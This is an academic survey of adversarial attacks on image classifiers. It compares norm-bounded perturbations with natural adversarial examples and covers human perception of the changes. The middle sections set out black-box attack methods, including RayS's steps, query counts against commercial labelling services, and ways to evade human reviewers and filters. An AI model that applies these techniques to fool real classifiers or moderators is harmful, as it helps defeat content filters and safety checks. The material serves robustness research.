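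Hendrycks and colleagues had already listed misleading backgrounds among the causes of error, so the disagreement is more about what the dataset should measure. Li and colleagues argue that pictures with several objects are unsuitable for testing a classifier. They say a good classifier should cope with odd backgrounds and small objects, but that it often works within a larger system in which another component finds the object first. When they used an object detector to find the object automatically, the detector built on ResNet-50 reached 10.23% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 3.91% for the plain classifier at the same image size.

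They therefore made a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the background matters less. They removed pictures with very small objects and pictures whose object ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. They then cropped the rest until the object filled about as much of the frame as it does in ImageNet. This left 3,286 pictures, fewer than half of the original set.

Li and colleagues also tested people on this set. They trained four volunteers on 600 ImageNet pictures and kept the two who scored at least 90% on a further 200. On 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus, these two scored 79.5% and 76.7%. For 553 of the pictures (92%), at least one of the two was right. The best network in the comparison, an EfficientNet-B7 with a form of adversarial training, scored 49.57% on the full set.

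Two people are too few for a reliable estimate of human accuracy, and ImageNet-A-Plus has gone through an extra round of filtering. Even so, given these results, 90% looks optimistic for a single person working without help. The condition that "people classify it correctly" also has to specify which people and how many of them, since about 8% of the pictures would fail it even if only one of two trained volunteers had to be right.

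### Borderline cases

Researchers have studied several kinds of image that meet some, but not all, of the conditions for a norm-bounded perturbation attack or a natural adversarial example.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked image classifiers by rotating pictures up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to roughly 10% of the image size. They tried 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles on each picture, and counted the picture as misclassified if any combination fooled the network. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 31%. Trying every combination worked much better than following the gradient, so the attack is more like a search through a small pool than like PGD. It computes a change to a starting picture, as norm-bounded attacks do, but the change exceeds the norm bound,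 as even a one-pixel shift usually does. The resulting picture isn't a natural adversarial example either, because it has been modified. A picture taken with a tilted camera can be one.

Neighbouring video frames are harder to categorize. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one "anchor" frame from each of 3,139 videos in two datasets, along with up to ten frames on either side, covering about 0.3 seconds each way. Four experts reviewed the pairs and removed about a fifth, mostly because the scene had changed too much or the label was wrong. The researchers then scored each classifier on the worst remaining frame for every anchor, and accuracy dropped by a median of 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. They note that this score would be identical to robust accuracy if the neighbouring frames were replaced by all images within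 ε of the anchor. The frames don't fit the norm-bounded definition, because a camera produced the change and nobody limited its size in pixels. They meet every condition for natural adversarial examples if someone selects the frames on which the model fails. Unlike the ImageNet-A photographs, they are variations on a starting image, and they are selected separately for each classifier instead of by a single filter model.

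A sticker on a stop sign changes the object before anyone photographs it. Song, Kushman and colleagues class stickers and graffiti as perturbation attacks, since the attacker starts from an existing sign. But a visible sticker changes some pixel values far beyond the usual l_∞ budget, so the attack exceeds the norm bound. It is harder to decide whether the photograph is a natural adversarial example, because the image itself is unmodified. Hendrycks and colleagues group printed images and objects designed to fool classifiers with synthetic attacks, so they require the scene to be natural as well as the file. This rules out a sticker that someone computed to fool a network, but not a band sticker that a passer-by put there for fun. The two photographs might be equally hard for the classifier, and telling them apart requires knowing why the sticker is there.

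A generator can make a realistic image without starting from a photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They then searched the generator's inputs for images that a classifier would get wrong but people would label as intended. For handwritten digits, they attacked a classifier certified on about 94% of test images against l_∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. They generated 1,000 images of each digit, all of which the classifier got wrong, and a majority of five human raters saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. This result is consistent with the certificates, which cover only changes to existing images. The generated digits fit neither the norm-bounded definition, which requires a starting image, nor the definition of natural adversarial examples,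 which must be real images.

Current papers nevertheless apply the term "natural adversarial examples" to generated pictures. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) write that their method can produce an unlimited number of them with a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise step by step. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) starts from a real photograph. A language model that can also read images proposes edits to the background, the weather or the object's material and colour, and an image editor makes them. The attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores for at most 100 attempts. The method fooled each of the eight classifiers tested more often than the earlier query-based attacks in the comparison did. The edited picture does not meet the "unmodified" condition, and the change has no norm bound.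 In this usage, "natural" means that the picture looks plausible, and the same language model judges whether it does.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "unrestricted adversarial example" but define it more narrowly than Song, Kushman and colleagues did. Their definition requires an original image that the model classifies correctly, so it excludes digits generated from scratch. People must give the altered image the same label as the original. They also rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the altered image's average rating must be within 0.2 of the average for unmodified images. Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks recolour pictures and three use diffusion models. None met the standard, and images from the most convincing attack scored 1.1 points below the real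 ones. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that fooling it may have required more conspicuous changes than fooling an undefended network.

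## What an attacker needs to produce each kind

An attacker using a computed perturbation has to find which pixel changes raise the loss, then get those exact changes into the network. An attacker who submits unmodified photographs can skip the calculation and usually has less trouble getting the input to the network, but loses most of the control over which picture fails and which wrong label it gets.

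### Finding a perturbation

An attacker who has the model's weights needs little compute to calculate a perturbation, since even 100-step PGD takes only a hundred forward and backward passes. Getting the weights is harder. Anyone can download an open model, but a company that sells image labelling over the web usually keeps its weights private.

An attacker without the weights may need only one query if a perturbation computed on a surrogate transfers to the target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that surrogates work much worse when their architecture differs from the target's, for example when a convolutional network stands in for a transformer. Using several surrogates at once reduces the problem.

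Other attackers rely entirely on the target's outputs. The most direct method is to raise one pixel value slightly, see how the classifier's scores change, and repeat for every value. Estimating one gradient this way takes about 150,000 queries for a 224 by 224 color image, while a white-box attacker can compute the gradient with a single backward pass. A hundred steps of PGD would take about 15 million queries.

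Practical attacks need far fewer queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares three attacks that use the classifier's scores but not its weights. The targets were the convolutional network Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks ran on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the target had classified correctly, with at most 10,000 queries per picture.

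| Attack | Inception-v3: success | Median queries | Mean queries | ViT-B/16: success | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,021 | 1,567 | 80.4% | 690 | 1,154 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 31 | 221 | 99.9% | 102 | 204 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 66 | 239 | 100% | 79 | 311 |

The means are well above the medians because the attacks succeed quickly on most pictures but take much longer on a few. On the hardest 5% of pictures for Inception-v3, Square Attack needed 2,779 queries on average. SimBA, which adds or subtracts randomly chosen patterns one at a time, is the oldest and slowest of the three. RIBA, Krone and colleagues' own method, draws perturbations from a random distribution and trains a small neural network on the attacker's machine to predict how well each will work. After every answer from the target, the attacker uses these predictions to update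 the distribution 120 times and also updates the network 40 times, so the method saves queries by using more of the attacker's own computing power.

These counts are for undefended classifiers and a budget of 0.05 (12.75/255), more than three times RobustBench's 4/255. A tighter budget or a defended network would raise them. When Krone and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, RIBA fooled it on 18 of 100 pictures, with a median of 414 queries. PGD, with full access to gradients and up to 10,000 steps, also succeeded on 18%. In this small test, hiding the weights gave the network no extra protection, although an attacker without them would have needed many more queries.

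Some services return only a label, without scores. An attacker can still measure how far a picture has to move in a given direction before the label changes. Liu and colleagues describe RayS, a well-known attack of this kind:

1. Choose a direction that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. RayS starts with all of them going up.
2. Find the smallest amount that changes the label, by repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie.
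3. Split the values into blocks, reverse one block at a time, and keep a reversal if the label now changes at a smaller distance.
4. Repeat with smaller blocks until the distance is within the budget or the queries run out.

The starting direction greatly affects how much an attacker must change the image. On ResNet-50, raising every pixel value changed the label only at an average distance of 0.518, about half a pixel's full range. Liu and colleagues build a starting pattern from the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries and reduced the average distance to 0.078. At a budget of 0.05, their full attack fooled ResNet-50 on 66% of 200 pictures within 100 queries and on 92% within 500. The best earlier method they tested reached 49.5% and 87.5%.

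They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision, and reported that 10 to 20 queries were typically enough. But some of these tests used a perturbation budget of 0.1, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit, so they are weaker evidence about changes that a viewer would miss.

The lowest query counts come from attacks that do most of their work before querying the target. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports a 93.71% success rate at producing a particular wrong label from DenseNet-169, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, with an average of 2.12 queries. Two queries reveal very little about the target, so the attack gets nearly all its information by distilling the attention patterns of other networks, which show which parts of an image most influence those networks. It was less effective against a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with a 64.05%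 success rate and about 60 queries.

### Delivering the exact pixels

All these counts are for a network that receives the attacker's pixel values unchanged. That is roughly the case when an attacker uploads a file to a service that passes it straight to the classifier, but many systems process the image first.

Suppose a website halves the width and height of each upload by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If the attacker has moved the four values in a block up or down by 4 steps at random, their mean moves by only 1.5 steps on average. Computed changes can be just as fine-grained. Liu and colleagues found that, among the most influential 2% of gradient values, the sign changed after about one value in convolutional networks and about two in transformers. An attacker can allow for the resizing, for instance by moving all four values together, but this requires knowledge of the system around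 the classifier as well as the classifier itself.

JPEG compression can also remove faint, fine-grained perturbations, particularly when the file is heavily compressed. This happens because the encoder represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each, usually more roughly for the fine ones.

Printing a perturbed image and photographing it alters the pixels, because the inks only approximate the colours and the photograph introduces changes in lighting, angle, blur and noise. The camera's pixels also don't line up with the printed ones, so each recorded value mixes several of the attacker's pixel values. Even so, when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed perturbed images and photographed them with a phone, a large share still fooled an ImageNet classifier. Perturbations made in one large step survived better than those refined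 over many small steps, probably because refinement fits a perturbation more closely to exact pixel values.

A subtle change to a real stop sign has to survive resizing and changes in light and viewing angle. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over avoids these problems and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

An ordinary photograph has already been through a camera, so compressing it again usually changes little that matters. The misclassification may still be fragile. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel across frames of a swimming alligator. ImageNet-A's photographs should be more dependable for an attacker, because two networks had to misclassify all ten crops of each one. But if the target uses its own camera and does not accept uploads, the attacker has to arrange a scene in front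 of it.

### The test set attack

The test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe involves no perturbation and works against any classifier that makes mistakes. An attacker who can try more than once submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong.

If the classifier misclassifies a share r of such images and the images are independent, the chance that the first failure comes on attempt n is (1 − r)^(n−1) × r. The expected number of attempts is 1/r. The adversarially trained Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 79.7%, so r = 0.203 and the attacker needs about 4.9 images on average. The chance of success is 60% within four attempts and 90% within ten.

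The same formula gives 4.4 and 5.3 attempts for the two undefended networks that Krone and colleagues attacked, which had clean accuracies of 77.3% and 81.1%. Square Attack needed an average of 221 and 204 queries on them. But Krone and colleagues tested only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so their attacker had to change the answer on a particular image, whereas the test set attacker can use any image that the network gets wrong.

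1/r also depends on what counts as an error. Top-1 accuracy on 1,000 classes counts a Norwich terrier labelled as a Norfolk terrier as an error, but few attackers would gain anything from that mistake. Counting only serious mistakes lowers r and raises the number of attempts. But an attacker can choose odd or cluttered photographs, which models misclassify more often than random benchmark pictures.

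A defence that lowers clean accuracy raises the error rate r, so the test set attack needs fewer attempts on average. In the 2019 preprint of "Natural Adversarial Examples", Hendrycks and colleagues report that adversarial training with PGD reduced a network's clean accuracy from 89.22% to 81.88%, which lowers the expected number of attempts from 9.3 to 5.5. The defence for CLIP that counteracts the attacker's perturbation with a second one cut clean accuracy from 59.72% to 41.91%, which lowers the expected number from 2.5 to 1.7. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences increased errors on the test set, and conclude that these defences made their models more vulnerable to the test set attack than undefended ones.

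The argument is stronger when attempts are limited. An attacker who can upload pictures freely will hardly care whether success takes nine attempts or six. But if a website bans people after one rejected upload, the attacker has to succeed on the first try, and the chance of that rises from 10.8% to 18.1% in the 2019 example.

Gilmer and colleagues looked at Not Hotdog, a popular phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog and is reasonably accurate on ordinary photographs. They searched Twitter for posts tagged #NotHotDog and found people fooling it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These people presumably had no special expertise and knew nothing about the network or its training data. Gilmer and colleagues regard the bar and the cone as test set attacks, since nobody had done much to stage them. The costume is further from anything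 the app is likely to have seen in training. The posts show that an untrained person can find failures, but we can't tell from them how many attempts it took, because people mostly post the pictures that worked.

### Copying known errors

In the introduction to their July 2019 preprint, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that attackers can mimic known errors. Classifiers make the same kinds of mistake consistently, so a person who has seen one can reproduce it with a new picture, without gradients or any access to the model.

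"Natural Adversarial Examples" lists errors that suggest ways to fool a classifier. Classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. They also tend to label tricycles as bicycles, and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators. An attacker who wanted the label "hummingbird" could try hanging up a feeder. If a method like this works half the time, the attacker needs two attempts on average, compared with about five for the test set attack.

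Goodfellow makes a related point about computed perturbations in his dissent within the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. For a given image and budget, the fast gradient sign method produces a single point, which has no volume in the space of images, so random search would never find it. Yet most undefended classifiers are very likely to misclassify that point, and an attacker can compute it directly. In both cases, knowing where to find errors helps the attacker.

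The passage about attackers does not appear in the 2021 conference version. That version still describes the mistakes as consistent and shared between models, but presents them as evidence of weaknesses in computer vision, not as a method of attack. The 2019 argument remains plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues collected existing photographs and checked which ones models misclassified. They did not have people compose new pictures from known errors. How often such pictures would fool an unfamiliar system also depends on how widely models share these errors.

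Collecting failures in advance takes little compute. Hendrycks and colleagues ran two networks on up to ten crops of each of their 81,413 dragonfly photographs, and 8,925 photographs survived the first filter. That took at most about 1.6 million forward passes, or 182 per survivor, which is comparable in compute to a 100-step PGD attack on one image. An attacker can run the networks on a surrogate without alerting the target, but a person still has to check the labels.

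### Being bound to one image or one label

The main objection to this is that many attackers cannot swap one image for another. Gilmer and colleagues take the distinction from earlier work on spam, which separates spammers who want to get any advertisement through a filter from those who need to deliver a particular message. Their example is someone who tries to harass a person by posting a compromising picture of them on a social network that screens uploads. A photograph of somebody else that fools the filter is useless to this attacker. If the attacker can't alter the picture, the attack works only if the filter already misclassifies it, and uploading the same file again will normally give the same result.

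Such an attacker has a reason to modify the image, but not necessarily by a small amount. Gilmer and colleagues tested larger changes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They attacked what was then the strongest defence against l_∞ perturbations, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing only the background, meaning pixels more than two steps away from a bright part of the digit, reduced accuracy to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line at a random angle across the image and tried again if the network still classified the digit correctly. This took a median of 6 queries. The line attack requires no access to the network's weights, no surrogate model and almost no skill, and a person can still read the digit.

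Random lines may work less well on colour photographs, where a thin stroke covers a smaller part of a more complex scene. *STROKE* (2026) applies a more refined version to 500 ImageNet pictures. The attacker adds strokes to the image and adjusts them according to the classifier's response, trying one new image per query. Since the strokes overwrite the pixels beneath them, the result is neither a natural image nor a norm-bounded perturbation of the usual l_∞ kind. An attacker therefore needs a norm-bounded perturbation only when they must use a particular image and keep the change to it very small.

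Natural search also gives an attacker little control over which wrong label the classifier gives. If the errors of a classifier with 79.7% clean accuracy were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, an attacker would need about 4,900 random images to get one particular label. In reality the errors are very uneven, so a lynx label for a Persian cat is easy to get, while other combinations may never turn up. A large pool helps, since the dragonfly shortlist must have contained at least 97 different wrong labels. But producing that shortlist took more than 80,000 photographs, and the attacker still has to accept whatever labels occur. Known recipes such as the hummingbird feeder allow some choice, but only among the associations that classifiers have learned.

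A perturbation can target any label, though a black-box attacker usually needs more queries to do this. On ImageNet, the older methods that *Latent Danger Zone* tested produced the chosen label for fewer than 13% of pictures, even with hundreds of queries. Being able to choose the label matters most to an intruder who has to pass for a particular employee.

| | Norm-bounded perturbation | Natural adversarial example |
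|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Weights, a similar surrogate, or repeated access to its answers | None for the test set attack; answers from the target or a surrogate for a systematic search |
| Skill | Some programming and machine learning, plus knowledge of any resizing or compression | Almost none to submit photographs; care in checking labels to build a collection |
| Cost | One to a few hundred passes with the weights; typically tens to hundreds of queries without them on an undefended classifier, at generous budgets | About five attempts for any error at 79.7% clean accuracy; thousands of photographs for rare errors |
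| Control of the starting point | None required: the attacker can work on an image that someone else chose | Free choice of photograph, but no way to make a particular one fail |
| Control of the wrong label | High with the weights; possible without them, usually at a higher cost | Low, apart from common confusions and known associations |

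## What people see in each kind of image

An adversarial image may have to get past people as well as the classifier. The attacker needs to know whether people can tell that someone changed the image, whether it makes them suspicious, and whether they still see the right object in it. The answers can differ, as with a sticker on a stop sign, which is an obvious change but looks like ordinary vandalism and leaves the sign readable.

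Researchers who use norm bounds often assume that if the norm is small, nobody can see the change, so nobody becomes suspicious and the right label stays the same. Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured the size of a change with a pixel norm. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and half used them because other papers did.

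### Norms as a measure of what people see

An l_p norm depends only on how far each pixel value moves, so rearranging the changes or making some pixels darker instead of lighter doesn't affect it. In *Mean Squared Error*, an article on measuring image quality, Wang and Bovik (2009) made one version of a photograph by adding 20 steps on the 8-bit scale to every pixel, and another by moving each pixel up or down 20 steps at random. Both versions are equally far from the original in every l_p norm, but the first is just brighter, while the second is visibly noisy.

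They also distorted a portrait of Einstein in six ways and adjusted each distortion until the mean squared error, the average squared change per pixel, was between 306 and 313. For images of the same size, equal mean squared error means equal l_2 distance. The brightened portrait still looks good, while the blurred and heavily compressed ones look much worse. Shifting the portrait slightly sideways gave an error of about 870, nearly three times as large, but hardly reduced its visible quality.

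A shift produces a large norm because each pixel takes its neighbour's value, which can be very different at a sharp edge. Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 picture is black and the right half is white. If the edge moves by one pixel, a viewer would not notice, but 672 values change by the full range. The l_∞ norm of the change is 1, the maximum, and its l_2 norm is 25.9, more than four times the maximum possible under an l_∞ budget of 4/255.

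A change can therefore have a large norm and still be invisible. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a change with a small norm can mislead people. They asked 399 people online to label small pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some saw the originals, others saw pictures perturbed to fool only a classifier, and the rest saw pictures with changes of about the same norm that were meant to fool people too. For the l_0 test, a member of the team edited digits by hand. For the other two norms, an algorithm chose perturbations that made the picture's structure as different from the original's as the norm limit allowed.

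| Budget | Accuracy on originals | Changed to fool a classifier | Changed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These budgets are larger than RobustBench's for CIFAR-10, about three times its 8/255 for l_∞ and twelve times its 0.5 for l_2. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, so the experiment does not show that labels are unreliable at the standard budgets.

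### When people notice a perturbation

Sen and colleagues measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants strengthened the perturbation step by step until the picture looked different from the original, which they could look back at to check. The 42 people who passed the attention checks did this for ten perturbation patterns on each of three photographs.

People noticed a fast gradient sign perturbation on the panda photograph when its largest change reached 4/255. In a photograph of a cat, they did not notice a change to a central box of 8 by 12 pixels until it reached 35/255, although Inception-v3 labelled the cat a lynx from 20/255 onwards. A defender who prepares for l_∞ changes of up to 8/255 would therefore miss some attacks that people can't see, and would guard against some visible ones.

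Other studies tested fixed perturbation budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected those at 4/255 and 8/255 with some consistency. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated pairs of original and perturbed images from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

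*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) proposes adding noise to photographs of a person so that an image generator cannot learn to imitate them. Its 26 volunteers saw pairs of face pictures side by side and said which one was perturbed, or that the two were the same. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. People guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, though the paper describes the result as threshold level.

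A reviewer usually has no original to compare with. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about images, tested this situation by showing people 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also wrongly flagged more clean images at 8/255, so some of the 27.4% were probably lucky guesses.

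In a second test, ten people saw 40 images, all perturbed at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack method but only about 30% from each of two others. How visible a perturbation is depends heavily on the attack method, even at the same budget.

The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is close to the point where people begin to notice a difference when they can compare the perturbed image with the original. Without the original, many people miss even a 16/255 perturbation. Perturbations are harder to hide when the classifier is defended, because an attacker needs larger or more structured changes to fool it. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network.

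### Distances proposed as replacements

One alternative to the norm is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and gives 1 if they are identical. It corrects some of the norm's errors. In Wang and Bovik's example, where the changes have equal norms, the brighter photograph scores 0.98 and the noisy one 0.40. But the shifted Einstein portrait also scores only 0.40, although it looks almost the same as the original. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can also err in the opposite direction. Swapping one actor's face for another's scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for adding noise to the original picture.

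Another alternative, LPIPS, measures how differently a trained neural network responds to the two images. A lower value means the images are more alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared several kinds of attack and found that LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed the changes. That correlation is across kinds of attack, so LPIPS may be less accurate for individual images.

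Sen and colleagues used a stricter test. If a distance measure matched human perception, all changes that people can only just notice would be equally far from the original. They divided the largest such distance by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. The l_∞ norm scored at least 14 on all three photographs. Distances based on the last hidden layer of Inception-v3 scored about 300 or more, and SSIM scored over 11,000. These two scores are probably so high because some of the patterns changed only one colour value of one pixel, which barely affects either measure. They did not test LPIPS.

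Recent papers use LPIPS but do not claim that their perturbations are invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average values of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and explicitly avoids calling any of these changes imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports 0.067 at 8/255, compared with 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it, but still says that people can see some perturbations if they look closely.

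A distance that always respects the true label is about as hard to build as a perfect classifier, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. If, under some distance, every picture of a dragonfly were closer to every other picture of a dragonfly than to a picture of anything else, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. A less reliable distance can still be useful, but its mistakes will leave some labels wrong.

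### Changes that alter the true label

When a change within the budget alters what the picture shows, the classifier should change its answer. If it doesn't, the changed image is what Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call an invariance-based adversarial example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. If x is the original image, x* the changed one, f the classifier and o the label a person would choose, then f(x*) = f(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x). Tramèr and colleagues add the condition ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. An ordinary perturbation attack changes the classifier's answer but not the label a person would choose.

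Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It resists most l_∞ perturbations, because a black pixel that rises from 0 to 0.4 still rounds to 0. But faint grey strokes could make a one look like a four to a person. These strokes would also round to 0, so the classifier's answer would not change.

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often such changes fit within common MNIST budgets:

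1. They took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts.
2. They changed the test digit to look more like that image, staying within the budget. For l_0, they kept only the groups of changed pixels that were needed.
3. They also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.
4. They asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unmodified, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

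| Change | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l_0, automatic (26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% |
| l_∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l_∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l_∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then checked how often classifiers matched people's new labels on the successful images. At 0.3, an undefended network matched 33% of the labels, and a network trained on PGD perturbations of that size matched none. These percentages come from a small number of images, but all the defended networks did worse than the undefended one.

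One certified defence was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same, and for these digits the answer should have changed.

A defender can usefully raise the perturbation budget ε only up to a point. Every image has a smallest change, ε*, that alters its true label. If a classifier keeps its answer for all changes up to a budget larger than ε*, it must get some altered images wrong. If the budget is smaller than ε*, the classifier may still fail on larger changes that leave the label intact, such as shifting the image slightly. Since ε* varies between images, no single budget suits all of them.

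Goodfellow wants ε to be as large as the true class allows and prefers the l_∞ norm, partly because images of different digits that are close in other norms are still far apart in l_∞. For example, a 7 and a 9 that are close in total pixel change differ by 0.996 in at least one pixel. But the hand-edited digits did not have to match a real image of another class, and for most of them, changing pixels by 0.4 was enough for people to see a different digit.

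Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained against larger perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks, and that even a network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to changes of 0.3 or more. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this vulnerability, because MNIST's digits are so neatly centred and straightened that few are ambiguous. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced it but didn't remove it.

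For photographs, they show that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change an image by an l_2 norm of 19, the same as adding random noise that they consider imperceptible. They also cite work in which an l_∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Both changes are much larger than the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows, so that budget probably preserves nearly all labels, but a budget of 16/255 would not reliably do so.

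In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought the trade-off was not yet apparent on ImageNet because no network was very robust. The best networks now keep over 60% accuracy under perturbations of 4/255, so the trade-off could become visible if researchers aim for robustness to larger perturbations.

### People with very little time

Computed perturbations can also make people choose the wrong label without changing the true one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. Participants had to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers had computed the perturbations against ten convolutional networks, each with an added layer that blurs the image towards the edges, as the eye does.

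The budget was 32/255, eight times the usual one for ImageNet, so the changes were visible. To check that degraded image quality alone didn't explain people's errors, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps almost the same statistics but hardly affects a classifier. Participants were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one, although the difference was only marginal for spiders and snakes. In the cat and dog task, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the real perturbation.

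In another test, neither available answer was right. For example, participants might have to label an image of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after the researchers had perturbed the image towards "dog". In all three tasks, participants chose the targeted label more often than chance, so the perturbation influenced which mistake they made.

The same pictures generally did not fool people who had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a brief glimpse gives the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, so it works more like a network that processes an image in a single pass. People with more time might be robust because of that feedback. They might also be vulnerable to other perturbations that attacks on such networks don't find.

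This has limited practical use for an attacker, because a content moderator who looks at each picture for one second has about 16 times as long as these participants did and sees no random patterns afterwards to interrupt them.

### Unmodified photographs

A natural adversarial example is an unaltered image, so there is no original to compare it with and no edited pixels to find. It may look cluttered or badly framed, but so do many ordinary photographs. A reviewer might become suspicious if one account uploaded hundreds of photographs of small, half-hidden dragonflies, but no single photograph would reveal the attack. Most people also label these images correctly, though perhaps less often than the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated.

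The object in the photograph can be completely visible because the attack depends on the person and the classifier disagreeing about what it is. A reviewer who sees a dragonfly with the wrong label beside it will spot the mistake, as will one who sees a perturbed panda labelled "gibbon". An imperceptible perturbation hides the tampering, but anyone who checks the label can still see the classifier's error.

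### When an attacker needs to go unnoticed

An invisible perturbation doesn't help an attacker if nobody looks at the image, as with the thief and the stolen phone, or an uploader whose pictures only a filter will check.

Even when people do look, a visible change does the attacker no harm if they want the attack to succeed, as the pirate's viewers do, or if they are neutral, which is how Gilmer and colleagues treat people who come across a harassing picture on social media.

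A human reviewer is a bigger obstacle because they can stop an attack they recognise. Sharif and colleagues give the example of airport security staff, who can detain a person in disguise. But the reviewer sees only the submitted image, so the attacker just has to submit one that doesn't look suspicious, whether it is heavily edited or an unmodified photograph. The attack also works only if the reviewer relies on the classifier's label, since otherwise they would correct it.

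Cases in which a person is present but must not notice the attack are hard to construct. Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant in a voicemail or a television advertisement. They have to assume that someone who might become suspicious is listening, and that the device doesn't confirm the command out loud, because a spoken confirmation would alert the listener anyway.

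An attacker who wants to exploit the same weakness for months has more reason to hide the attack, because the operator may examine the inputs after something goes wrong. A perturbation that people miss could pass a quick check of the stored images, though software may still find it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a fixed attack method produces inputs with detectable statistical patterns, but that attackers who adapted to such detectors have defeated many of them. If the attacker used an unmodified photograph, the operator's only evidence is the wrong label and perhaps an unusual number of similar uploads.

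Unmodified photographs also give the attacker better deniability. Someone who uploaded a holiday picture of a dragonfly can claim not to have known that it would fool the classifier, and nothing in the picture would prove otherwise, but someone caught with a perturbed file has to explain why its pixels differ from the original in just the way that fools the classifier.

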